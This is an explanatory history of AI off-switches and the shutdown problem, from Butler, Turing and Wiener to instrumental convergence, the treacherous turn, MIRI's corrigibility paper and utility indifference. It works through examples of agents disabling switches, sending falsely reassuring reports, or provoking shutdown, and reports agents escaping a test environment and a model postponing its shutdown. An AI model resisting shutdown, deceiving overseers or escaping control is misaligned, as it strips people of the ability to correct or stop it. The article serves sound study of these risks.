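# Off-Switches and Shutdown in AI Safety: The History of the Idea and Its Reception Among Researchers

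## What is an off-switch for an AI system, and why is it a research problem?

An off-switch, or kill switch, is any way for people to stop an AI system from running. On a household robot, it may be a button. People might stop software in a data centre by sending a command to a server, cancelling a password the software needs, or cutting the power.

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, are interested in the off-switch because it looks like the safeguard of last resort. If a system misbehaves, somebody turns it off. *The Off Switch*, a set of slides from the University of California, Berkeley, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, attributes this view to an invented sceptic named Sarah, who sees no need to worry about existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) while people can still turn the machines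 off. The slides then list possible problems: stopping the system may be expensive, people may find it hard to tell whether they need to stop it, and shutdown may be technically awkward. They class these as "ordinary" engineering challenges, and add an "extraordinary" one, which is that the system may act to prevent its own shutdown. Most research on off-switches exists because of that possibility.

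### Stopping, interrupting and not deploying

An interruption is a temporary stop in which a person halts the system or takes control of it, after which it may carry on. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a forced change of behaviour. An operator sends a signal, and for a time the machine follows substitute instructions, such as stepping back from a cliff edge or ceasing all movement. The difference from a final shutdown matters most for machines that learn, because a machine that its owner interrupts every week acts on what it learned from earlier interruptions, which it could not do after a final shutdown.

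A refusal to deploy comes earlier, when a developer decides not to put a system into use. Some AI companies' safety frameworks distinguish further steps. Meta's, as tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prescribes "do not release" for a model at its high risk level and "stop development" for one at its critical level. Neither step is an off-switch or removes the need for one, since a developer can run a system for months before anyone outside the company uses it. According to *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way onto the open internet in July 2026, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

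Some real cases fall between these categories. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was restored worldwide on July 1. The episode was closer to an interruption, although people called it a kill switch, and it applied to a service with many users rather than to one misbehaving machine.

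### The vocabulary of agents

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A crude policy for a cleaning robot is "if the floor ahead is dirty, clean it; if the battery is low, go to the charger."

In reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation of what happened and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward it can expect. In most formal work, later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The designer picks a discount factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward by it once for every step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

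Utility is a related number that ranks whole outcomes rather than single steps. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the largest sum. When researchers write that such an agent "prefers" one thing to another, they mean that the first has the higher expected utility, and they are making no claim about feelings.

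An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A cleaning robot, for example, goes to its charger because it can't clean floors with a flat battery. Staying switched on can also be an instrumental goal and, according to a well-known argument, is one for agents with almost any final goal.

Most AI agents in use today fit these definitions loosely. They consist of a language model, which produces text, and a program that turns some of that text into actions. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends it. The goal is also less exact, because an instruction typed into a language model is only one influence on its output, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) observes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced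 AI*. So a result about an agent with one exact goal may or may not apply to a chatbot with access to tools, and much of the later disagreement depends on whether it does.

### Three questions

People who argue about off-switches are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether anyone can physically stop the machine, some whether the agent will allow it, and some whether people will decide to stop it in time.

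A machine with a single plug is physically easy to switch off. An AI agent is harder to stop when its work is spread over a model, several tools and rented cloud servers, because the developer, the customer and the server company can each halt only a part. An abrupt halt can also be dangerous. Perez draws a comparison with chemical plants, where cutting the power at the wrong moment may release heat and pressure that the running process had held in check. One reason for optimism is that the program around a language model is conventional software, so revoking its credentials or cutting its connection will halt it whatever text the model produces.

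Whether an agent will allow itself to be shut down depends on both its capability and its propensity to undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, separates the two, with propensity meaning how often and why a system uses the capability. An agent could be able to disable its off-switch but never do so, or it could try at every opportunity and fail each time. A test that measures only capability or only propensity therefore can't establish how dangerous the agent is.

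People may fail to use an off-switch even when the machine is simple. Early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. In Perez's account, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and no one pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did; he died ten days later. Trained professionals fail in a similar way. Pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Stopping an escalator or abandoning a landing is a much simpler decision than shutting down a profitable AI service on disputed evidence.

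Conitzer states the same worry explicitly for AI. Any plan that relies on people switching a system off requires them to judge correctly when to do it and then to act on that judgment. "Neither is a given," he writes, since the system may be hard to assess and its benefits hard to give up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes up a distinction between active and passive loss of control from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems work around human oversight or against it. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do or because they trust the systems too much, and this can happen even with an agent that would stop as soon as anyone asked.

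The reply "just pull the plug" therefore addresses only the physical question, not the other two. But the three questions affect one another. An agent that can mislead the people watching it does not need to reach the switch, because it can influence whether they decide to use it.

### A robot with no fear of the switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine's incentive to resist shutdown comes from its goal, because an agent that maximises expected utility cannot achieve its objective once it is off. The paper is responding to some participants in the debate who have argued that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had built in a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, puts the point more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

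A small calculation shows how this works. A cleaning robot earns 1 point for each hour of cleaning and has 10 hours to work. There is an even chance that its owner stops it after hour 4. If the robot simply cleans, it can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points.

Now suppose that the robot can spend the first hour disabling the switch. It then cleans for the other nine hours with no risk of being stopped, which earns 9 points. Since 9 is more than 7, a robot that maximises its expected points disables the switch. The calculation includes neither fear nor any value placed on survival, so the robot would have no reason to stay on if being off cleaned the floors just as well.

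The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of a stop is p, leaving the switch alone earns an average of 10 − 6p points, so tampering earns more only when p is above one in six. With the original even chance, tampering that took more than three hours would earn less than leaving the switch alone.

An owner might try to prevent tampering by giving the robot bonus points when it is stopped at hour 4. A bonus of 3 points is too small, because leaving the switch alone is then worth 8.5 points and tampering is worth 9. With a bonus of 8, the robot gets 12 points if the owner stops it and 10 if the owner does not, so it has a reason to provoke the stop, perhaps by knocking over a vase. A bonus between 4 and 6 points works, but only because tampering takes a whole hour. If tampering took a minute, the bonus would have to be almost exactly 6. Because a robot that tries to trigger its own switch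 is little better than one that tampers with it, the philosopher Elliott Thornley states the shutdown problem in three parts: design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, that does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a stranger variant, in which the agent's task is to shut down and it receives some reward for each step towards doing so. If the agent treats those steps as valuable in themselves, it has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them.

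### What the example assumes

The robot is assumed to have a fixed goal, to know about the switch, to be able to reach it, and to place no value on obedience. Researchers have disputed each of these assumptions, at least as a description of the agents people will actually build.

The robot's goal is fixed: it counts hours of cleaning, whatever its owner thinks of the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose an agent that is unsure what its owner wants and treats a press of the switch as evidence about it. Suppose the owner stops the robot only on days when cleaning from hour 5 on would ruin the floor, losing 1 point for each of those hours. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 7 points. With this scoring, disabling it yields 9 points on a good day but 3 − 6 = −3 on a bad one, an average of 3, so the robot does better to leave the switch working. This result depends heavily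 on the owner pressing the switch at the right times.

The assumption about knowledge also fails if the agent simply doesn't know it has an off-switch. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, predicts resistance from an agent that understands enough of the world to see that it won't achieve its goal if it is off. A robot that doesn't know about its switch expects 10 points from cleaning and 9 from spending an hour fiddling with its casing, so it cleans. Ignorance is a poor safeguard for a capable agent. Orseau and Armstrong look for a more reliable one, a learning method that leads the agent to act as if it will never be interrupted again, however often it has been interrupted. They offer this as a counter-example to the claim that a highly intelligent agent must resist interruption.

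Whether an agent can reach its off-switch depends partly on engineering. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around, and a robot whose switch is in a locked room has no 9-point option. It is less clear how long a lock would hold against an agent that is good at getting through locks, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment are a reason for some caution.

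The example looks least like the systems now in use in how it treats obedience. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that the usual argument leaves these out. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. In the robot example, any penalty above 2 points for tampering would mean the robot does better by not tampering. The penalty is hard to specify because the designer would have to list in advance every action that counts as a violation, as the Berkeley slides point out about a similar fix. Researchers have therefore looked for a more general disposition to accept correction, which they call corrigibility.

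There is some evidence on how far present models already have it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a stop request partway through, and gave the same recordings to seven current models. The models could check whether a request came from the authorised operator. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on which of three kinds of task they were doing, far less often than the robot, which tampers every time. But no model complied in every scenario, and some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. One of them, Kimi K3, put off a scheduled shutdown, giving as its reason that a software fix was "complete and unsubmitted". That is close to the reasoning the robot's arithmetic would produce, although a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

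## What was said about switching machines off before AI safety research existed?

Engineers fitted machines with brakes and stop buttons for generations before anyone worked out what a machine might gain by disabling them. Their machines could be hard to stop, but only for physical or human reasons.

### Brakes and stop buttons

In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which run the length of a train and let the engineer brake from the locomotive. Until then, brakemen on many trains had gone from car to car setting the brakes by hand. The purpose, in the statute's words as quoted by Perez, was that the engineer of a train "can control its speed."

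British regulators and railways also planned for failures in the stopping system, so that a failure would stop the train. From 1889 the Board of Trade could order "self-applying" brakes on passenger trains, which come on if the connection along the train breaks. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 applied similar thinking to signals. Crews clipped small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail behind a stalled train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go forward cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Many chemical plants now have shutdown systems that work in a similar way, bringing the plant to a safe state when they lose power.

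The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, ISO 13850, requires that a single human action set off the stop and that the stop override every other function. Any rider can press the button on an escalator, which is risky because an abrupt halt can throw people down the steps. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

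Switching a machine off can also remove a safeguard. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train of crude oil overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive. Following railway instructions, firefighters shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers, which left no engine running to maintain the air pressure. Air leaked from the brakes, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

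These are serious difficulties, but none of them comes from the machine's response to its own switch. A train resists stopping only through momentum, as Perez puts it, and the law has long assumed that people may evade a stop order while machines "stay inert." Deliberate sabotage also fitted this assumption. The malware later named Triton, which investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was written by people to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Stopping a train once doesn't change how it brakes the next time, so engineers could test a brake thoroughly and then rely on it.

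### Samuel Butler and dependence

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, was the first well-known writer to doubt that people could get rid of their machines. In June 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, arguing that machines would succeed humans as the dominant creatures on Earth. The letter, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reproduces, calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine.

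Butler then anticipated the reply that nobody could do such a thing. If so, he wrote, the damage was already done, because people had created something they couldn't destroy. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, he reasoned that the machines would treat people kindly, since they would depend on people much as people depend on the lower animals.

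His novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the idea further. It describes a country where, according to History of Information's *In his Novel "Erewhon" Samuel Butler Describes Artificial Consciousness*, a revolution had destroyed most mechanical inventions. The Erewhonian author who started the revolution concedes that nobody could abolish machinery altogether. He argues that if every tool, garment and piece of mechanical knowledge were taken away at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. After years of arguing over whether to spare a type of laundry mangle, the Erewhonians therefore destroy only inventions less than 271 years old.

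Writers disagree about how seriously Butler meant any of this. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), reads him as ridiculing opponents of the machine age, while Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* presents him as a man who feared what he described. The joke about the mangle supports Proudfoot's reading. But the point about dependence is sound even if he was writing satire, and it applies even to machines that can't think or defend themselves. People can have complete physical control of a switch and still depend too heavily on the machine to turn it off, which is a familiar worry about the AI services that businesses now rely on.

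### Turing's remark about the power supply

Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, said in *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. He said that at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way Butler's *Erewhon* describes.

Turing's remark about the off-switch comes from a different talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on May 15, 1951. He spends most of it defending the claim that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Near the end, he says that many people dislike the idea, which he calls an irrational argument against it, but he grants that they have some reason to. A machine that can think might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if we could keep such machines subservient, "for instance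 by turning off the power at strategic moments," he says we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing was granting a safeguard for the sake of argument, though people sometimes quote the middle of that sentence as if he were proposing one. The words "even if we could" leave open whether the switch would work, and he goes on to say that even if it did, people would still be troubled by no longer being the most intelligent things around. He compares this to being superseded by the pig or the rat, except that the new danger is much closer, and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. Proudfoot reads the line about the power as a joke with a good deal of common sense in it, which seems about right. Turing doesn't mention speed, dependence or resistance in the broadcast as obstacles to using the switch.

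Earlier in the talk, Turing says that we need not understand the consequences of the orders we give a machine, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination to plant a seed, and that we should be pleased when the machine surprises us. He doesn't connect this to switching machines off, but an operator who can't foresee what a program will do may also have trouble telling which moments are "strategic".

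Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later quoted Turing's broadcast at the start of *The Off-Switch Game* and asked how hard it would be to do what he described.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to explain at length why a working off-switch might still be useless. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may not always be able to interfere with a machine, even one they made.

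Norbert Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he objected that this may take longer than the machine needs to finish its work. Criticism would then come too late to matter, just as working brakes don't help a driver who sees a wall too late to stop.

Wiener then distinguished the power to intervene from the information needed to use it. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he receives no reliable signals about the position of his limbs. The people in charge "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had had to look up the charm for stopping it in his master's library,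 he might have drowned before he found the page.

In this argument, a machine's speed matters relative to how quickly its operator gets information. Wiener's most ordinary example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A person could follow everything that happens in the factory, but it makes bottles faster than the owner gets his information.

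Wiener also raises a problem other than speed. He writes that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Many a clever Greek slave, he suggests, must have controlled his Roman master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes. This comes close to the idea of a machine that works against its own off-switch, but Wiener does not explain why a machine would do so.

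Wiener's evidence was also thin in places. He pointed to checkers (draughts) programs that learned from experience and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the people who had written them. In his view, they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control." The makers could no longer predict the programs' moves, which matters for Wiener's argument about information, but they could still stop the programs by cutting the power.

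Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program, a checkers player that ran on IBM computers, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

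Samuel was right that a checkers program wants nothing, and his reply is a fair answer to anyone who fears a rebellion. It is much weaker against Wiener's main argument, because the bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by following instructions. Samuel doesn't consider the cleaning robot, which disables its switch only because that serves the goal its programmer gave it, but his phrase about subsidiary intentions even allows for such a case.

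Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." Commenting on one of Wiener's calmer papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation."

Wiener's remedy was to take more care before starting the machine. If people can't interfere once it is running, because its action is too fast and irrevocable, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues open *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper on machines that learn what people want, by quoting that warning. Others seem to have come across the essay after reaching similar conclusions independently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical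 Consequences of Automation"*, describes a "strong overlap" between the essay and the forum's discussions of AI risk, though this doesn't show that Wiener influenced them.

### Good's condition

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, suggested that keeping a machine under control could depend on the machine itself. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

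Good's proviso is odd because it relies on the machine to supply the method of controlling it. People could trust that advice only if the machine were already docile, since otherwise it might give them a method that didn't work. The obstacle here is that the machine might resist, not that it is fast or indispensable, since such a machine could still be docile. Good doesn't say why a machine might not be docile or how anyone would make it so.

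### Asimov, Brown and HAL

Fiction had taken up the subject earlier. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of stories about computers, traces the theme of machines turning on their makers back to Butler's 1872 novel. A few later works describe something more specific than a general threat from machines.

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) set out his Three Laws of Robotics. In order of priority, a robot must not harm a human being, must obey orders, and must protect its own existence. A robot told to switch itself off would therefore have to do so, unless it judged that someone would come to harm as a result. In the story, the ranking fails because the makers of an expensive robot have strengthened its drive to protect itself, and a man sends it on a dangerous errand with a casually worded order. Its drives to obey and to protect itself balance, so it circles the danger without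 finishing the job or coming back.

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story about a page long, depicts a machine that resists being switched off. Engineers link all the computers of the inhabited universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." One of the engineers leaps for the switch, but before he can reach it, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

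In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), two astronauts suspect a fault in HAL 9000, the ship's computer. They discuss disconnecting it where it can't hear them, but it reads their lips. They depend on HAL to run the ship, so they would have to cut off its higher functions and leave the automatic systems going. HAL kills one of them and locks the other outside, telling him that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it.

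## How did resistance to shutdown become a research problem?

Between 2001 and 2015, a handful of researchers argued that almost any capable machine with a goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown. By this argument, other capable machines would share HAL's motive to protect its mission, even if a viewer could blame HAL's violence on bad design. By 2015 the researchers had also stated the problem mathematically, but they couldn't solve it.

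### Survival as a by-product

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to design what he called a Friendly AI, a system that would treat people well and keep doing so while it rewrote its own code.

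Yudkowsky noticed that some intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals, and he called them convergent. Survival is one, but in his account it is only a by-product. An ordinary goal is more likely to be achieved if some capable agent is around to pursue it in the future. A second agent with the same goal, newly arrived from the star Aldebaran, would do just as well as the first, but the easiest way for an agent to ensure that such an agent exists is to stay in existence itself.

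He also listed exceptions. An AI whose final goal is to terminate itself has no reason to survive, and neither does one that has finished an irreversible task. A convergent goal does not override the final goal it serves, so he thought convergence was "not a killer problem" for an AI with the right final goals.

He took more seriously the risk that an AI would protect its goals from its own programmers. Suppose an AI has three goals and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI judges the change by its current goals, which include the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it refuses but only two if it gives way, so it refuses. It would presumably also resist a programmer who wanted to stop it in order to edit it.

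Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to restrain an AI that could rewrite itself. He wanted an AI that would treat its goals as guesses about what is right and its programmers' statements as evidence, which would give it a reason to let them correct it. In one of his examples, the AI is 90% sure that something is friendly until a programmer types that it isn't. Given his assumptions about how often programmers make mistakes, the AI should then be 99.9% sure that the thing is unfriendly. But he warned that this design would achieve nothing if the programmers' signals merely raised or lowered the weight on a goal, because the AI might then pursue the signals themselves.

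### The argument from instrumental goals

Later papers usually cite the version of the argument that Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, wrote for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals, almost whatever those goals were.

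He doubted that barriers would hold a system that improves its own code for long, and predicted "an arms race of measures and countermeasures." A system that couldn't get past a barrier through software would have a reason to persuade or trick a human operator into making the changes for it. He also doubted that built-in aversions would work. A system with a "revulsion" to editing its own machine code would still gain from becoming more capable, so it would have a reason to look for improvements that the revulsion didn't cover.

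Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its general form in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to work out means to an end, which an agent could apply to any end.

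Applied to an off-switch, the argument of Omohundro and Bostrom looks like this:

1. The agent picks whichever action it expects to serve its final goal best.
2. For nearly any final goal, the agent can do more by running than by being off.
3. The agent understands that people may switch it off, and it has some way to make that less likely.
4. Doing so would cost the goal less than it can expect to gain.
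5. Nothing else the agent values, such as obedience to people, outweighs the gain.
6. Therefore, the agent acts to make its shutdown less likely.

The conclusion follows easily from the premises, so most of the dispute is about whether they describe machines that people will build. In Yudkowsky's exceptions, running for longer doesn't help the agent achieve its goal. The premise that resisting is worth the effort fails for the cleaning robot if tampering with its switch takes too many hours. The orthogonality thesis gives only limited support to the premise about obedience, because it implies that a very capable agent could place no value on obeying people, but not that developers would fail to train that value in. Thorstad has since attacked the argument on similar grounds, while Thornley has proved theorems about when agents will interfere with a shutdown button.

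Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a problem of timing, which he called the treacherous turn. An agent whose goals differ from its makers' may do best to behave as they wish until it is strong enough to escape correction. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent and open resistance today would succeed 5% of the time. Resisting now is then worth 5 on average. If waiting a year would raise the chance of success to 90%, waiting is worth 90, minus whatever the agent loses by behaving well for that year. During that year, its behaviour would look the same to its makers as that of an agent that accepts correction.

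Bostrom's argument weakens a reassurance Yudkowsky offered in 2001. Yudkowsky expected programmers to see several dozen obvious failures before one slipped past them, which would give them time to react. He also allowed for a nightmare case, in which an error first appears when the AI is already clever enough to hide it. Bostrom explained why an agent might want to hide it.

### A very small field

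Few people were working on any of this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about systems that only answer questions, said the most common approach to AI risk was to hope that it was no problem. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) suggests how informal the work was. Yudkowsky said at the meeting that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, and described MIRI's mission as "just go do it." His next task was to describe several open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft."

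A year later, MIRI's October 18 announcement, *New paper* (2014), named Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as the three members of its Friendly AI research team. They had written the announced paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. They presented it the following January at a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas.

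*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) has eight references, five of which concern the behaviour of advanced AI. Four people wrote those five, and two of them, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, also co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

### What "corrigible" means

*Corrigible* is a rare English word that means "able to be corrected." Soares and his co-authors made it a technical term without explaining why they chose it. MIRI presented corrigibility as a new problem area.

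Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four conditions. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agents it builds have to be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

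Soares and colleagues first rejected two simple fixes. One was to add penalties to the agent's utility for deception, for blocking the button, and so on. But an agent that could gain from misleading its programmers would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the designer's definition of deception. This is close to Omohundro's point about the revulsion, but Soares and colleagues go further. They liken adding penalties to building a refrigerator into a toaster that burns bread, and they object to the agent running such a search at all, even if everyone expects it to fail.

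The other fix is to make the agent uncertain about its utility, which resembles what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2001. Suppose programmers build an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, expecting to correct it if necessary by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. It would accept correction about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. The authors call the example overly simplistic, and it does not rule out better ways of using uncertainty.

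### A model with one button

Soares and colleagues then studied a much smaller case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal utility is their first attempt to describe what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility rewards the agent for shutting down.

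The task is to combine the two utility functions into one that meets five requirements. The agent should have a reason to shut down after the shutdown button is pressed, but no reason to prevent or cause a press. It should have a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should maximise the normal utility.

The obvious combination uses the normal utility if nobody presses the button and the shutdown utility if somebody does. Whether it works depends on how much a shutdown is worth. Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. It can simply work, which yields 10 if nobody presses the button and leaves a 50% chance of a press. It can send its programmers a falsely reassuring report, which lowers the yield to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. Or it can alarm them, which also lowers the yield to 9 but raises the chance to 90%.

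If shutting down after a press is worth 2, simply working has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The false report has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent deceives its programmers. The same sums for other values of a shutdown give these results:

| First action | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply work | 6.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Reassure falsely | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
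| Alarm the programmers | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a shutdown worth 20, the agent alarms its programmers so that they will press the button. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. If the agent can change the chance of a press, it will accept some loss to lower that chance whenever a shutdown is worth little enough, and to raise it whenever a shutdown is worth enough. They consider the incentive to cause a press potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

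In this example, any value between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe, but the range shrinks as manipulation gets easier, as with the cleaning robot's bonus.

The designers could set the value at exactly 10, the most that the agent can get without a press. That works here, but they would have to know the figure in advance, and it may change while the agent is running. If the agent wins a lottery and can now get 100 without a press, it has an incentive to avoid a shutdown worth 10, and if its prospects fall below 10, it has an incentive to seek one.

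### Utility indifference

Armstrong had described a way around this problem in a 2010 report on what he called utility indifference. His idea was to keep adjusting the value of a shutdown so that the agent always expects to do equally well with or without one. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives the shutdown utility after a press, plus a correction:

correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody presses

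Both expectations are for the first action that the agent actually took.

If shutdown is again worth 2 and the agent simply works, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8. The agent gets 10 without a press and 2 + 8 = 10 with one, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. If it sends the false report, the correction is 9 − 2 = 7, and it gets 9 either way. Alarming the programmers also yields 9. Simply working is therefore the better choice, and would be even if manipulation lowered the agent's payoff by only a thousandth of a point. The lottery is no longer a problem either, because the correction rises with the agent's prospects.

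The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button. By then, its first action has fixed the correction at 8, so shutting down yields 2 + 8 = 10. Carrying on yields only 0 + 8 = 8 if its shutdown utility is 0.

This short formula is enough to make the agent shut down on request and to keep it from sacrificing anything to make a button press more or less likely. Until the agent learns whether the button has been pressed, it chooses exactly as it would if it had only the normal utility and believed nobody would press the button.

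### What the correction leaves undone

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and the repair would take time away from its work, it leaves the wire loose.

The agent has no reason to build obedience into other machines either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project with heavy machinery, for which it writes the software. Suppose that software that halts the machinery after a button press takes slightly more effort to write, so the agent's normal utility is 9.9 instead of 10. If the agent instead writes software that ignores the button, the machinery will keep moving after a press, and the shutdown utility for that is −1,000. But the correction is then 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after a press the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. With software that obeys the button, it gets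 9.9 whether or not anyone presses. The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the button, and would do the same if the penalty were a million, because the correction always cancels the penalty.

According to Arbital, the fault comes from the minus sign in the correction, which makes the agent expect more compensation the worse things would go after a press. For the same reason, the agent would delete the shutdown function from its own code if that made it slightly better at its normal work. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

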